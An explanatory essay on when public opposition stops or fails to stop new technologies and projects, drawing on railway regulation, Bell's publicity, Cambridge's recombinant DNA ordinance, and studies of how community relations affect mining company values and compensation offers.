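Nuclear power and GM food are famous partly because their opponents won so much. Other technologies also met fierce early opposition but became ordinary, and most people have forgotten that anyone objected. A list of famous backlashes leaves those technologies out, so it cannot show how often opposition wins.

### The selection problem

Social scientists call this mistake "selection on the dependent variable", which means choosing cases by the outcome one wants to explain. A doctor who studied only patients killed by a disease could describe how it kills but could not estimate the chance of surviving it.

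In *What Do We Know About Movement Emergence and Success?*, the sociologist McAdam describes how he and Hilary Boudet tried to avoid the problem by starting with places instead of protests. They studied how residents responded in 20 American communities where companies had proposed energy projects risky enough to need a federal environmental review. Only one community produced an opposition movement, which was short-lived and tame, and 24 of the 28 protests in the study took place there. In almost a third of the communities, people came to welcome the project as a source of jobs.

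Opposition looks much more powerful in a study that begins with disputes. *Movements Shaping Climate Futures* (2020) mapped 649 cases of resistance to energy projects, and more than a quarter of the projects ended up cancelled, suspended or delayed. Both findings can be true. Suppose that one proposed site in 20 produces a movement, and that a quarter of those movements stop or delay the project:

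0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125, or about one project in 80

This comparison only illustrates how much the starting point matters. The two studies cover different projects and define opposition differently, and 20 communities is a small sample. Opponents can also stop a project by suing or speaking privately with an official, without forming a movement.

McAdam concludes that a project's objective risk is a poor predictor of whether people will resist it. People first have to agree that the project threatens them, and they usually need an existing group, such as a church or a club, to act through.

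Railways, the Bell telephone company and genetic research in Cambridge, Massachusetts, all survived organised opposition. Like the earlier cases, these were chosen for their outcome, though here the outcome was survival. They help to explain how an industry can outlast its opponents, but they don't show how often this happens.

### American railways and the Granger laws

Farmers in the American Midwest depended on railways to get their grain to market, and many of them detested the companies. Between 1850 and 1871 Congress had given railway companies well over 100 million acres of public land to help fund construction, so critics could argue that the companies owed the public something in return. But the companies charged what they liked wherever they had no competitor, as the National Archives' *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)* explains. Several railways might compete for traffic between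 two cities, while a town along the way had only one line. Its farmers might pay more to send grain part of the distance than a city merchant paid for the whole journey. Large shippers also got rebates, often in secret, but a single farmer did not ship enough to bargain for one.

Many farmers belonged to the Grange, a society founded in the 1860s to help isolated rural communities. In the early 1870s its supporters persuaded several state legislatures to pass what became known as the Granger laws, which capped railway rates or set up commissions to control them. The railway companies challenged the laws in court and lost. The Supreme Court set out its reasoning in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), a case about a state limit on what Chicago grain warehouses could charge for storage. It held that owners who put their property to a use in which the public has an interest must accept some public control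 over it, and it applied the same reasoning to railways in a group of related cases.

Farmers gained little from this victory. The National Archives describes state regulation as ineffective, incompetent and even corrupt, and in 1886 the Supreme Court's *Wabash* ruling barred states from regulating journeys that crossed state lines. By then, according to vLex's *Interstate Commerce Act 24 Stat. 379 (1887)*, Congress had considered more than 150 railway bills in nearly twenty years. It passed one within four months of the ruling.

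The Interstate Commerce Act of February 1887 made railways the first American industry subject to federal regulation. It made concessions to shippers and passengers. Companies had to charge "reasonable and just" rates, display them at every depot and give ten days' notice before raising them. The act banned rebates and generally prohibited charging more for a shorter trip than for a longer one on the same line. It created a five-member commission to enforce these rules and barred anyone who held railway shares from sitting on it.

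The railways had fought the state laws but were less united against the federal one. By 1886 some railway managers supported it, according to the University of Groningen's *The Interstate Commerce Act*. A ban on rebates would have protected them from their largest customers, who could otherwise demand ever bigger discounts.

Binding rules probably weren't what reconciled the public to railways, because for a long time the rules did not work. The Theodore Roosevelt Center's *Interstate Commerce Act* describes the law as nearly forgotten until two further acts, in 1903 and 1906, gave the Interstate Commerce Commission real strength. Railways kept carrying the harvest throughout those years because farmers had no other way to move it. Few farmers had wanted to get rid of the railways. They wanted fairer prices, so they demanded regulation.

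Native Americans received no such concessions. Zweifel-Keegan points out in *What can history teach us about data center resistance?* that railways allowed the army to control land the United States had previously held only on paper, and that they hastened the killing and removal of the people who lived there. The railways outlasted Native resistance because the government crushed it, not because Native Americans came to accept them.

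### The Bell telephone company

When Theodore Vail became president of the American Telephone & Telegraph Company (AT&T) in 1907, many Americans disliked the company, which controlled a network of local telephone companies known as the Bell System. This was partly because earlier managers had aggressively suppressed competitors, according to *AT&T* (1977), an article in the *Journal of Advertising*. The company had usually stayed silent when criticised. In 1908 Vail hired an advertising agency and began placing many announcements in national magazines. They argued that one company should run the whole network as a public service, and made little effort to sell telephones. Vail condensed the argument into the motto "One policy, one system, and universal service".

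Vail combined this campaign with a concession. He told shareholders in an annual report that public regulation "has come to stay" and that it ought to stay. *For Public Control*, a newspaper article of the time, described the report as surprisingly frank. Accepting regulation served Vail's interests, because it made a monopoly easier to defend. According to the Telecommunications History Group, he was determined to keep the telephone in private hands at a time when many European governments ran their own telephone networks. State commissions were already beginning to regulate telephone companies, and in 1910 Congress extended the railway commission's powers to communications, as the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Interstate Commerce Act of 1887* records.

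In 1913 the US attorney general forced Vail's next concession. AT&T had to give up Western Union, the dominant telegraph company, and let independent telephone companies connect to its regional long-distance lines. The historian Richard R. John calls the settlement a humiliating defeat that AT&T's publicists disguised by naming it the "Kingsbury commitment" after the vice president who handled it. Many later writers took the name at face value and described the settlement as a generous gesture.

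People at AT&T believed that the publicity had worked. Page (1928), in *Public Relations and Sales*, told a company conference that under Vail the public had become convinced that the telephone system should be a monopoly. Arthur Page was in charge of AT&T's public relations, so he was crediting his own department's work. Better evidence comes from the historian Roland Marchand, whose work Lasar (2010) summarises. The Federal Communications Commission's investigation of AT&T in the mid-1930s attracted almost no public support, even though the Depression had made big business unpopular. Corporate analysts almost all credited thirty years of advertising, but they had no way to test that belief, and state commissions had been regulating telephone companies for most of those thirty years.

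John is much more sceptical about the campaign. It did not prevent the antitrust suits that ended in settlements in 1913, 1956 and 1982, the last of which broke up the Bell System. It also did not stop the federal government from taking over the telephone network during the First World War. John thinks Bell's publicists had their greatest success with historians. A government economist found in 1939 that Bell had subsidised almost every book about the company.

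The advertising and the regulation arrived together, so nobody can cleanly separate their effects. They also depended on each other, since the advertisements promoted a monopoly that answered to the public, and customers could take complaints to a commission. Regulation probably did more to remove the original grievances, because it limited what the company could charge, and the 1913 settlement protected the rivals the company had been crushing. Advertising may have done more to persuade Americans that a regulated private company was better than a public one, though the wartime takeover may also have helped, because telephone charges rose under government control. Monsanto's 1998 British campaign suggests that advertising alone might have achieved little. Monsanto also presented itself as a servant of humanity, but it gave shoppers no new power to hold it to that claim.

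### Recombinant DNA in Cambridge

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists make by joining DNA from different organisms, usually so that bacteria will copy it. In 1974, many molecular biologists were worried enough about the technique to put off some experiments voluntarily. After a conference at Asilomar in California the following year, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, drew up safety guidelines. The guidelines ranked laboratories from P1, with the fewest precautions, to P4, with the most.

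Harvard University wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, and in February 1976 it announced a public meeting in the classified advertisements of a local paper, without mentioning recombinant DNA. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how some of Harvard's own biologists objected, a weekly paper put the dispute on its cover in June, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called hearings. Vellucci had been picking fights with Harvard for years, and he was shrewd enough to see that people in a crowded industrial city would worry about what a laboratory put down its drains.

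On 7 July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium. Scheffler writes that this covered all recombinant DNA work, but Science for the People, a group of radical scientists who had campaigned on the issue, complained at the time in *Current Opinion* (1976) that it covered only P3 and P4 experiments. The group's version is probably right, since its members were following the matter closely and thought the moratorium too narrow. The council later extended the moratorium by three months, and the chairman of the city's review board said university scientists had agreed to this, according to Strike's *Council Extends DNA Experiment Ban; Wald, Meselson Debate Gene Research*.

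The review board was unusual. The city manager, James Sullivan (1976), wrote to the council that he had left out both research scientists and known partisans. He said the scientists disagreed with one another and it would be hard to find any without a fixed opinion. He appointed nine residents, including a structural engineer, a nurse, a nun who worked for a hospital, two doctors and a former mayor. They met twice a week for about four months and heard both sides like a jury, according to Cambridge Day (2026). In December they unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with some additional rules.

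On 7 February 1977, the council voted nine to none to make the board's recommendations law. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines compulsory and banned the most hazardous experiments. Laboratories had to train their staff, keep out rats and insects, and try to check whether experimental bacteria were surviving in workers' intestines. Each institution's safety committee had to include a community member, and a new city committee would review every proposal. The city could fine violators $200 a day and close their laboratories.

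Both sides had given something up. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reports that Vellucci first proposed a complete ban, lost, and then voted for the ordinance while filing a written statement of his opposition. Councillor Barbara Ackermann argued that a ban would be futile because scientists would work in their basements in the next town. The moratorium delayed researchers less than the word suggests, because Harvard's new laboratory was not due to be finished until June 1977 and MIT's had been ready only since late December, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*. But the restrictions did hurt researchers. The MIT virologist David Baltimore complained that Cambridge prohibited work that was legal under the national guidelines.

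### Why biotechnology companies came to a regulated city

The NIH guidelines did not bind companies that took no federal money. When Biogen, a young biotechnology company, looked for an American site in 1980, one of its investors warned against Cambridge because of the local committee. Biogen's managers still preferred Cambridge, partly because it was near MIT and Harvard. Internal documents that Scheffler found also give a political reason: the battle there "has been fought", while the outcome in neighbouring towns was uncertain.

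A 1978 ordinance had accidentally repealed the city's rules, and by then the committee barely existed. Biogen helped to revive the rules and extend them to industrial production. The company agreed to sterilise its waste, monitor its workers' health, admit inspectors and pay fees. It opposed only a full public review of its permit every year, because it was about to spend millions of dollars on a building that the city could then shut down at any renewal. The city settled for annual inspections. In April 1981 the council passed the new rules by eight votes to one and made companies help pay for enforcement. "Why should we pay for the profits of private industry?" one councillor asked, in The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*.

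The Genetics Institute, another new company, first tried to open in neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules. In January 1981 about 200 residents came to discuss its plans. The company's co-founder, Mark Ptashne, said he would swallow anything it made in the laboratory, but this did not reassure them, and the company withdrew. Scheffler treats the episode as evidence that uncertainty put companies off more than regulation did. But the Harvard Crimson's *DNA Firm Withdraws Bid Amid Regulation* reports that Somerville's mayor said the company left because a proposed ordinance would limit its future research. The draft would have banned P3 work, which Cambridge allowed, so the strictness of the rules evidently mattered too. After further trouble with neighbours in Boston, the Genetics Institute moved to Cambridge in 1982.

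In June 1982, while Biogen was negotiating to build a larger plant in Cambridge, one of its technicians poured five gallons of genetically engineered bacteria down a sink. The company's president had to take samples from the sewers and answer to city officials, but the plant still opened the next year. Cambridge needed tax revenue from businesses because factories had been closing for decades and a 1980 state law had limited taxes on homes. At the opening, Vellucci said he had "no fear of recombinant DNA as long as it paid taxes", according to *From Controversy to Cure*.

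About 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits in Cambridge, and some ninety communities in the Boston area have adopted rules of their own. The industry's trade association encouraged towns to copy the Cambridge ordinance, partly because banks wanted proof that neighbours would not delay a laboratory before lending against it. The ordinance probably did less to anchor the industry in the city than Feldman and Lowe (2008) argue in *Consensus from Controversy*. Cambridge had two of the world's leading research universities, and biotechnology also flourished around San Francisco, where companies often chose towns with lenient rules or none. The ordinance may have influenced whether a company settled in Cambridge or a neighbouring town, but it is unlikely to have created the industry.

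Much of the original fear also faded over time. Cambridge Day reports that nobody has linked a public health crisis to recombinant DNA research in the fifty years since the hearings. By 2023 local disputes over laboratory construction were entirely about nuisance, according to the Cambridge Public Health Department's *Municipal Biosafety Oversight* (2023).

### Persuasion, rules, benefits and dependence

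Dependence explains the railways' survival best. Farmers could not do without them, whereas British shoppers could easily do without GM soya, and supermarkets removed it within months. People are likely to demand fairer terms from an industry they need, but may stop buying from one they can avoid. Dependence does not make people content, though, and it was the source of the farmers' grievance.

No biotechnology company was paying taxes in Cambridge yet when the city voted in 1977, so visible benefits cannot explain that vote. They do help explain why no residents came to the hearing to object when Biogen applied to expand in 1982. By then the rules had made the industry tolerable, and the tax revenue gave the city a reason to want it.

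Persuasion worked in Cambridge when the audience could refuse. The review board listened to scientists for months and accepted most of what they said, but it could have recommended a ban, and it added its own conditions. In Somerville, Ptashne offered residents only his confidence, and they had reason to be wary because biologists themselves had been alarmed a few years earlier.

All three cases involved binding rules, but so did nuclear power. American reactors needed federal licences from the start, and the public still turned against them. One difference is that the Atomic Energy Commission promoted the technology it regulated, while the Cambridge committee worked for the people who lived beside the laboratories. Another is that safety requirements for reactors kept changing during construction, a problem Biogen wanted to avoid when it argued against annual permits.

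A formal process can also fail because people do not trust those who run it. In the 1970s, Minnesota farmers opposed a high-voltage power line that would cross their land and bring them no benefit. They went to hearings and filed legal complaints, then concluded that the county and utility commissions were serving special interests. Some, calling themselves "bolt weevils", shot out thousands of glass insulators and toppled transmission towers. Zweifel-Keegan writes that the state eventually sent in troopers and the sabotage delayed power lines for years.

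## Did companies that invested in community relations do better?

Mining companies that got on well with the people living near their mines were generally worth more than companies with similar deposits and worse relations, and their shares fell less when a dispute broke out. Whether investing in community relations was the reason is harder to tell, because researchers have mostly measured how companies and local people treated each other and have rarely known what the companies spent.

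Nearly all of this evidence comes from mining because geologists can estimate how much metal a deposit holds, and the owner's share price shows what investors will pay for it. If investors pay much less than the metal appears to be worth, researchers can test whether poor relations with local communities explain the gap.

### What a delay costs

The sabotage in Minnesota delayed power lines for years, and delay is also the most common financial cost of conflict for mining companies. For *Conflict translates environmental and social risk into business costs*, Franks, Davis and colleagues (2014) interviewed 45 people, most of them from mining, oil and gas companies, and studied 50 mining projects with prolonged or serious conflicts. Protesters blockaded 25 of the projects, people died in 21 of the conflicts, and companies suspended or abandoned 15 of the projects.

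Several interviewees gave the same estimate for a large mine. If it costs between $3 billion and $5 billion to build, each week of delay costs about $20 million in net present value, meaning the value today of money the mine will earn in future. The company still owns the metal, but it has to wait longer for its profits, and money that arrives later is worth less. Suppose that a mine's future profits are worth $10 billion today and that investors expect a return of 10% a year. Putting everything off by one week then costs:

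$10 billion × 0.10 ÷ 52 = about $19 million

The interviewees' estimate is therefore believable for a very profitable mine. A mine with future profits worth $5 billion would lose half as much by waiting, although it might also have to pay idle workers and contractors.

Franks and colleagues checked the estimate against the published accounts of a Latin American mine, where a nine-month delay during construction in 2010 added $750 million to the project's costs. Nine months is about 39 weeks:

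$750 million ÷ 39 = about $19 million a week

The two figures agree, but they measure different things. The interviewees described postponed production, while the $750 million was extra project cost, and a company might have to bear both. The check therefore supports little more than the rough scale of the estimate.

Delay costs far less before building starts. Interviewees thought that a company lost about $10,000 a day in the early stages of exploration and up to $50,000 a day once it had begun drilling. The biggest losses come from abandoning a project altogether. In 2003 the owners of Tambogrande, a proposed mine in Peru with reserves valued at $253 million, wrote off $59.3 million after abandoning it. The developers of Esquel in Argentina wrote off $379 million in 2006 and gave up projected reserves of $1.33 billion. In the Indian state of Orissa, a subsidiary of the mining company Vedanta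 had a $1 billion refinery at Lanjigarh, meant to run on ore from a nearby hill. India's Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that mining there could go ahead only if the local village councils agreed. All 12 refused, so the company had to get the refinery's ore elsewhere.

Companies were most likely to suspend or abandon a project if the conflict came during the feasibility stage, when they were working out whether and how to build, or during construction. People first feel the effects of a mine in these stages, often along with an influx of temporary workers. Campaigners also organise around official decisions, most of which come before a mine opens. Once the mine is running, the company has already spent its money on the site and has revenue to protect. Changes are also expensive by then, and the government has more reason to defend the mine. A dispute during construction is especially bad for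 the company because it is spending heavily and earning nothing, while its opponents can still hope to win.

The timing of conflict also affects how a company responds. Franks and colleagues found that early conflict was more likely to make a company withdraw or fundamentally redesign a project. When conflict came later, companies tended to adjust the design or add social programmes, which compensate people for harm without reducing it.

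The researchers chose projects with serious, well-documented conflicts, so these figures cannot show what conflict with neighbours costs an average mine. Some interviewees also had a reason to favour high estimates. Community relations staff said they needed to learn the "language of costs" to win arguments inside their companies. One company reviewed about a dozen projects and attributed more than $6 billion of costs over two years to "nontechnical" risks, which included permit delays and national politics as well as community conflict. Its community relations staff got more support afterwards.

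A company that knows the cost of conflict may simply budget for it. One company had added a 50% margin to a project's construction budget to cover delays caused by the community. Franks and colleagues warn that companies could become skilled at this accounting without addressing the causes of conflict.

### What investors paid for 26 gold mines

If conflict is this expensive, investors should pay more for a mine that is unlikely to face it. Henisz, Dorobantu and Nartey (2014) tested this in *Spinning Gold*, using 26 gold mines and the 19 listed companies that owned them between 1993 and 2008. They had to measure how well each company got on with its stakeholders, meaning everyone who can affect the mine or is affected by it, because companies don't report this in their accounts.

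Henisz and colleagues built the index by coding news reports. According to their 2011 draft, research assistants read every article in a large database that mentioned a mine or its owner. They recorded more than 50,000 events as who did what to whom, such as a minister praising a company or villagers blocking its road. They scored each event from −10 for extreme conflict to +10 for the closest cooperation, using a list of over 5,000 verbs and phrases. Only events that involved the company itself, about half of the total, counted towards the index.

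For each mine, the researchers then calculated a running average of the scores over about two years. They multiplied each report's weight by 0.8 for every quarter that had passed, so a report from a year earlier counted for about 41% as much as a new one.

They also estimated the net present value of each mine's gold from the size of the reserves, the expected profit on each ounce and the time needed to dig it up. In simplified form, their model of a company with one mine was:

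market value = chance that the mine goes ahead on schedule × value of the gold

Investors paid only about 28 cents for each dollar of gold, a 72% discount. If every mine were certain to go ahead on schedule, the market value should roughly equal the value of the gold. When Henisz and colleagues used the stakeholder index to help estimate the chance that a mine would go ahead, the unexplained discount fell to between 13% and 37%, depending on how they built the model.

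An invented mine shows what this means. Suppose that its gold has a net present value of $1 billion and that the stock market values the company at $280 million. Ignoring stakeholders, the discount is:

1 − (280 ÷ 1,000) = 72%

Now suppose that relations are poor, and the index suggests only a 40% chance that the mine will go ahead on schedule. The gold's expected value is then $400 million, and the discount becomes:

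1 − (280 ÷ 400) = 30%

The share price is the same in both calculations. Investors looked far too pessimistic in the first, but they look fairly reasonable once the model allows for gold that may stay in the ground. A second hypothetical mine has identical gold but much better community relations, which give it an 80% chance of extracting its gold and an expected value of $800 million. At the same 30% discount, investors would pay $560 million for it, twice as much as for the first mine.

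The published result therefore means that differences in stakeholder support help explain why investors valued some gold much more highly than other gold, not that a typical company could shrink its own discount from 72% to 13% by improving relations with its neighbours. An executive at Gabriel Resources, one of the companies in the sample, told the researchers that two otherwise identical mines could differ tenfold in value because "one has local support and the other doesn't".

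Henisz later made the bolder claim, in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Mining for Stakeholder Cooperation*, that cooperative relationships were worth twice as much as the gold. The model does not really allow that comparison, because it multiplies the gold's value by the chance of extracting it, so neither is worth anything to shareholders without the other.

### Did good relations cause the higher values?

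Henisz and colleagues found no sign that high market value had produced the good relations, as it might have if companies with valuable shares had more money to spend on schools and roads. A company's earlier market value did not predict how well it later got on with its stakeholders, and future changes in those relations did not predict its present value. Large increases in a mine's gold reserves did not provoke hostility either.

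These checks make simple reverse causation unlikely, but they cannot rule out a common cause. Competent managers may both run a mine efficiently and treat its neighbours well, and investors could value the company mainly for its efficiency.

The index also covers governments, suppliers and campaign groups, as well as the mine's neighbours. A hostile government can destroy a mine's value whatever the neighbours think. In August 1998, for example, the Democratic Republic of Congo announced that it would terminate a 25-year agreement it had signed the year before with Banro, another company in the sample. The researchers also found much the same results whether they counted only businesses that dealt with the mine or left those businesses out. The index may therefore have measured a general mood around each mine, of which local consent was only one part.

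Political risk probably accounts for some of the result too. In the 2011 draft, including the stakeholder index alone raised the price investors appeared to pay from 28 cents to about 52 cents per dollar of gold. The larger improvements came from versions that also included how hard it was for each country's government to change its policies.

News coverage is an imperfect record of what people near a mine think. A community with no newspaper and no allies in the capital can be angry for years without producing a reported event, which is consistent with Vanclay's point about silence and consent. Companies can also arrange favorable coverage by inviting reporters to a ribbon-cutting. But investors read the same newspapers, so the index may measure their beliefs about community relations better than it measures the relations themselves.

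The companies were also unusually exposed to local disputes. Each owned between one and three mines, all outside the United States, Canada and Australia, so one dispute could threaten the whole business. By contrast, AGL Energy was a large Australian company that planned to extract coal seam gas near the town of Gloucester. When local opposition threatened to delay its approvals, Credit Suisse cut its valuation of the company by 2.9%, according to Franks and colleagues. A technology company with dozens of data centres is more like AGL than the owner of a single gold mine. A local dispute could still ruin one of its projects but might have little effect on its shareholders.

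### Goodwill in a crisis

Good relations might also work like insurance, limiting a company's losses when something goes wrong. The same three researchers examined this in a 2012 working paper, which they developed into *Not All Sparks Light a Fire* (Dorobantu, Henisz and Nartey, 2017). They looked for moments when somebody important turned against a mine, or an existing critic became more hostile, and measured what happened to the owner's shares.

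This kind of research is called an event study. It compares a share's actual return with the return that its usual relationship to the market would predict:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

If a share would normally have risen 1% on a given day but fell 2%, its abnormal return was −3%. Researchers add up these differences over several days around the event and assume that the news caused them.

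*Stakeholder Capital and Performance in Tough Times*, a 2012 working paper by Dorobantu, Henisz and Nartey, estimated that one extra point of goodwill on a 20-point scale reduced the loss in a company's market value from a serious event by about 3 percentage points. Its example is Gabriel Resources, which wanted to dig a gold mine at Roșia Montană in Romania. In March 2007 members of the Romanian parliament visited the site and criticised the project, and over seven days the company lost $82 million, or 9% of its market value. According to the model, it would have lost about $55 million with one more point of goodwill.

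The researchers also found that individuals and organisations that already liked the company tended to defend it or question the accusation, while those that disliked it became more critical. Dorobantu adds in *How Strong Stakeholder Bonds Can Help Firms Avoid a Crisis*, her summary for Harvard Law School's corporate governance forum, that the first reactions matter a great deal because they influence how other people react. A mayor who speaks up for a mine can make a crisis less likely, and a protest on the first day can make one more likely. Opponents do not need to coordinate, since they can all read the same news.

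The crisis research compares the same company at different times, which helps rule out permanent differences between good and bad companies as an explanation. It is weaker evidence for long-term investment, because the working paper measured goodwill over only the previous 100 days. A low score could mean that a dispute was already under way, and investors might have expected it to get worse. The research also uses the same 19 companies and much of the same coded news as the valuation study, so it does not independently confirm that study's findings. Dorobantu and colleagues expected smaller effects in other industries.

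A separate study, *The Value of Names* (Raschky, 2023), reports that mining companies named in news coverage of an activist's assassination lost a median of $100 million in market value. The effect was strongest on quiet news days, when more investors were likely to see the story. This supports the idea that harm to a community costs shareholders money when it is publicized, but it does not show that shareholders gain from ordinary community relations work, such as a well-run community office.

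A study of product recalls by Dylan Minor, described in the working paper, points in a similar direction. Minor found that companies with a record of avoiding harm lost less value when they had to recall a product, but that those that had also done a lot of visible good got no extra protection.

### Agreements with Indigenous communities in Canada

A community benefit agreement is a contract in which a developer promises money, jobs or protections to the people who live near its facility. A company can choose to negotiate and pay for such an agreement, unlike general goodwill. Dorobantu and Odziemkowska (2017), in *Valuing Stakeholder Governance*, studied how the stock market reacted when mining companies announced these agreements with Indigenous communities in Canada. They started with an official list of 352 agreements and excluded some, including those that had no announcement or coincided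 with other company news. This left 148 agreements, signed by 95 companies between 1999 and 2013.

On average, the market's reaction was too close to zero to distinguish from chance. Investors did not consistently treat an agreement as good news, but they reacted very differently depending on which community had signed:

- Reactions were better when the community had strong legal rights to its land. Some modern treaties in effect allow a community to veto a mine.
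- Reactions were also better when the community had a history of protests and blockades.
- Reactions were worse when the community had often gone to court. The researchers had expected the opposite, and they suggest that investors feared a hard bargain or further lawsuits.

This pattern implies that investors valued an agreement mainly when the community could otherwise have stopped the mine. It gives some numerical support to the concern in Stuart and colleagues' review about communities that cannot impose costs on companies.

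Agreements may still be valuable to companies even though the average was zero. The terms are usually secret, so investors learn that a company has reduced the risk of conflict but not how much it is paying. A community that bargains well may receive most of what its consent is worth, leaving little gain for shareholders even if the company needed the deal. Investors also reacted less favourably when an announcement gave financial details, which suggests that they were considering the price of the agreement.

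The detailed findings rest on little data, because the estimates compare agreements signed by the same company and many of the 95 companies signed only one. Dorobantu and Odziemkowska illustrate the importance of land rights with the Diavik diamond mine, where Rio Tinto's shares did about 7% worse than expected around an agreement in 2000 and nearly 3% better around a new one in 2013. Between the two agreements, the Tłı̨chǫ communities that signed had gained much stronger rights. But Rio Tinto is one of the world's largest mining companies, so an agreement at one mine is unlikely to have moved its shares by anything close to 7%.

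One estimate cited by Dorobantu and Odziemkowska put the cost of such an agreement at Voisey's Bay, a very large Canadian nickel mine, at between 1.35% and 3.9% of gross revenue, depending on metal prices. At those rates, a mine with revenue of $1 billion a year would pay its neighbours between $13.5 million and $39 million a year. One or two weeks of delay would cost a large project roughly the same amount, based on the estimate of $20 million a week. This comparison makes the agreement look better than it should, because the payments last as long as the mine does and the delay might never happen.

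Agreements can also lose their appeal to the people who signed them. In Canadian Mining Journal's *Indigenous groups push for mine ownership, not just benefits*, Jason Rasevych of Ginoogaming First Nation argues that fixed payments don't give communities a share of the gains when metal prices soar. Some communities now want to own part of the mine instead.

### Conga and Quellaveco

Conflicts over water at two large mining projects in Peru show what can happen when a company redesigns a mine in response to its opponents, and when it does not do so in time.

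| | Minas Conga | Quellaveco |
|---|---|---|
| Majority owner | Newmont | Anglo American |
| Main products | Gold and copper | Copper |
| Stage at the time of the conflict | Construction | Before construction |
| Estimated cost | $4.8 billion | $3.3 billion, then $5 billion after the redesign |
| Outcome | Suspended in November 2011 and still stalled in December 2025 | Under construction from 2018 and open from September 2022 |

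Minas Conga was to be an extension of Yanacocha, Latin America's biggest gold mine, with production due to begin in 2015. The plan would have destroyed or transformed four mountain lagoons, using two to supply the mine with water and two to hold its waste. Peru's government approved the environmental study in 2010, so the company had its permits. Protests grew in October 2011, and in November political leaders in the Cajamarca region called a general strike. Newmont suspended construction at the government's insistence, according to HeraldNet's *$4.8 billion Peru gold mine project suspended*.

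Newmont reported capital spending of $1.455 billion on Conga between 2010 and 2012. It later removed the project from its official reserves and told American regulators, in a filing quoted by the campaign group Earthworks, that it did not expect to develop Conga "for the foreseeable future". Rochabrun's *Illegal miners are digging gold at a $4.8B Newmont site in Peru* reports that in December 2025 Peru's prime minister said illegal miners were working part of the site and polluting the rivers with mercury. He was arguing for legal mining, but if he was right about the pollution, stopping Newmont did not fully protect the water.

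Quellaveco, in the southern region of Moquegua, had an even slower start. The government privatised the deposit in 1993, but construction had still not begun in November 2011, when a local environmental group filed a complaint with the World Bank Group's ombudsman, according to CAO's *Peru*. Farmers feared losing their water, and many people objected to permanently diverting the main river. The conflict had halted investment by the time a newly elected regional government brought the two sides together.

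The talks lasted 18 months and produced 26 commitments on water, the environment and social development, according to Anglo American (2022). The company agreed to take its water from other sources and to restore the river after mining. It also built the Vizcachas dam, which supplies farmers with good-quality water. The mine mostly uses water unfit for farming. IIMP's *Track 8* describes a local committee that monitors the commitments, which include a development fund of one billion soles.

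The redesign was expensive. Franks and colleagues report that it raised the estimated cost from $3.3 billion to $5 billion. The final bill was $5.5 billion, including $0.6 billion for dealing with the Covid-19 pandemic. At $20 million for each week of delay, the extra $1.7 billion is equivalent to 85 weeks:

$1,700 million ÷ $20 million = 85

Quellaveco produced more than 300,000 tonnes of copper in both 2023 and 2024, and had reached one million tonnes in total by November 2025, according to Creamer Media's *Anglo American's Quellaveco mine hits 1Mt copper milestone*. Anglo American waited about six years after the talks to start building, but Conga has been stalled for far longer. By this rough measure, the concessions were worth making.

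Anglo American's willingness to negotiate is only one possible explanation for the different outcomes. Quellaveco's opponents objected before construction, when the company could still change the design, whereas Newmont was already building. The regions also differed. *¿El pasado importa?* (*Does the past matter?*, 2017), a case study of Moquegua in a Peruvian sociology journal, contrasts regions where conflict persists and talks make little progress with others where local officials and civic groups have learned to manage disputes. Anglo American might have failed in Cajamarca, while Newmont might have succeeded in Moquegua if it had been more flexible. Anglo American also made its largest concessions after conflict had stopped the project, so this is not a case of a company avoiding conflict by investing in good relations in advance.

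The dispute over Quellaveco continued after the mine opened. In 2019 Peru's Congress still listed it as an active conflict, over claims that the company had broken its commitments. Campaigners quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Peru* (2026) say the company has yet to keep several of them, above all a promise to build a dam on the Asana River, and that diverting the river destroyed about seven kilometres of aquatic habitat. Communities demanded the dam again when Anglo American's shareholders met in April 2026, according to London Mining Network (2026), which campaigns against the industry's abuses. After local irrigators and officials gave the company eight days to act, it signed a formal commitment to build the dam, Ground News reports.

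## Does paying a host community win its consent?

Offering people money to accept an unwelcome project can make them more likely to refuse it. The best-known evidence is a spring 1993 survey by the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee in a Swiss region where planners were considering an underground store for nuclear waste. They asked 305 residents whether they would permit the store in their own community, and 50.8% said yes. When they asked again, adding that parliament had decided to compensate everyone who lived there, 24.6% said yes.

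Each respondent heard an offer of 2,500, 5,000 or 7,500 Swiss francs per person per year. The median household in the survey earned 5,250 francs a month, so the top offer would have given a couple almost three months' income every year. The size of the offer made no significant difference to acceptance. *Crowding-out* (2013), a Solving for Pattern blog post about the economists' 1997 article, also reports a second survey, of 206 residents, in which acceptance fell less sharply, from 41.0% to 27.4%.

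### Crowding out or a sign of danger?

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee attributed the fall to crowding out, the effect by which an offer of money weakens a person's civic or moral reason to agree. A resident might accept nuclear waste because the whole country used the electricity and the waste has to go somewhere. Once money is on the table, saying yes can feel less like doing a duty and more like making a sale. In simplified form, a resident agrees if:

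civic reason + payment > expected harm

Suppose a resident's civic reason for agreeing is worth 10,000 francs a year to her, and she expects 8,000 francs' worth of harm. She agrees without payment. If an offer of 5,000 francs removes her civic reason, she has only the money to weigh against the harm, so she refuses. She would accept an offer of 9,000 francs.

By this reasoning, the residents who heard the highest offer should have been more willing to accept than those who heard the lowest, but they weren't. This fits better with a rival explanation, that people may take an offer as a sign of danger because they assume nobody would pay them to put up with something harmless. The payment then raises the harm they expect, and a bigger payment may raise it further. When Frey and Oberholzer-Gee asked about this, few respondents said that generous compensation made them suspect a greater risk,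 though people don't always know why they have changed their minds.

The Swiss survey also asked everyone both questions in the same order, and some may have heard the second as a test of whether they could be bought. A later German experiment on new power lines avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to different offers and asking each person only once. *Does financial compensation increase the acceptance of power lines* (2017) reports that payments to the community had no effect on acceptance and that payments to individuals reduced it. The result could reflect either crowding out or people taking the offer as a sign of danger, but it makes question order an unlikely explanation for the Swiss result.

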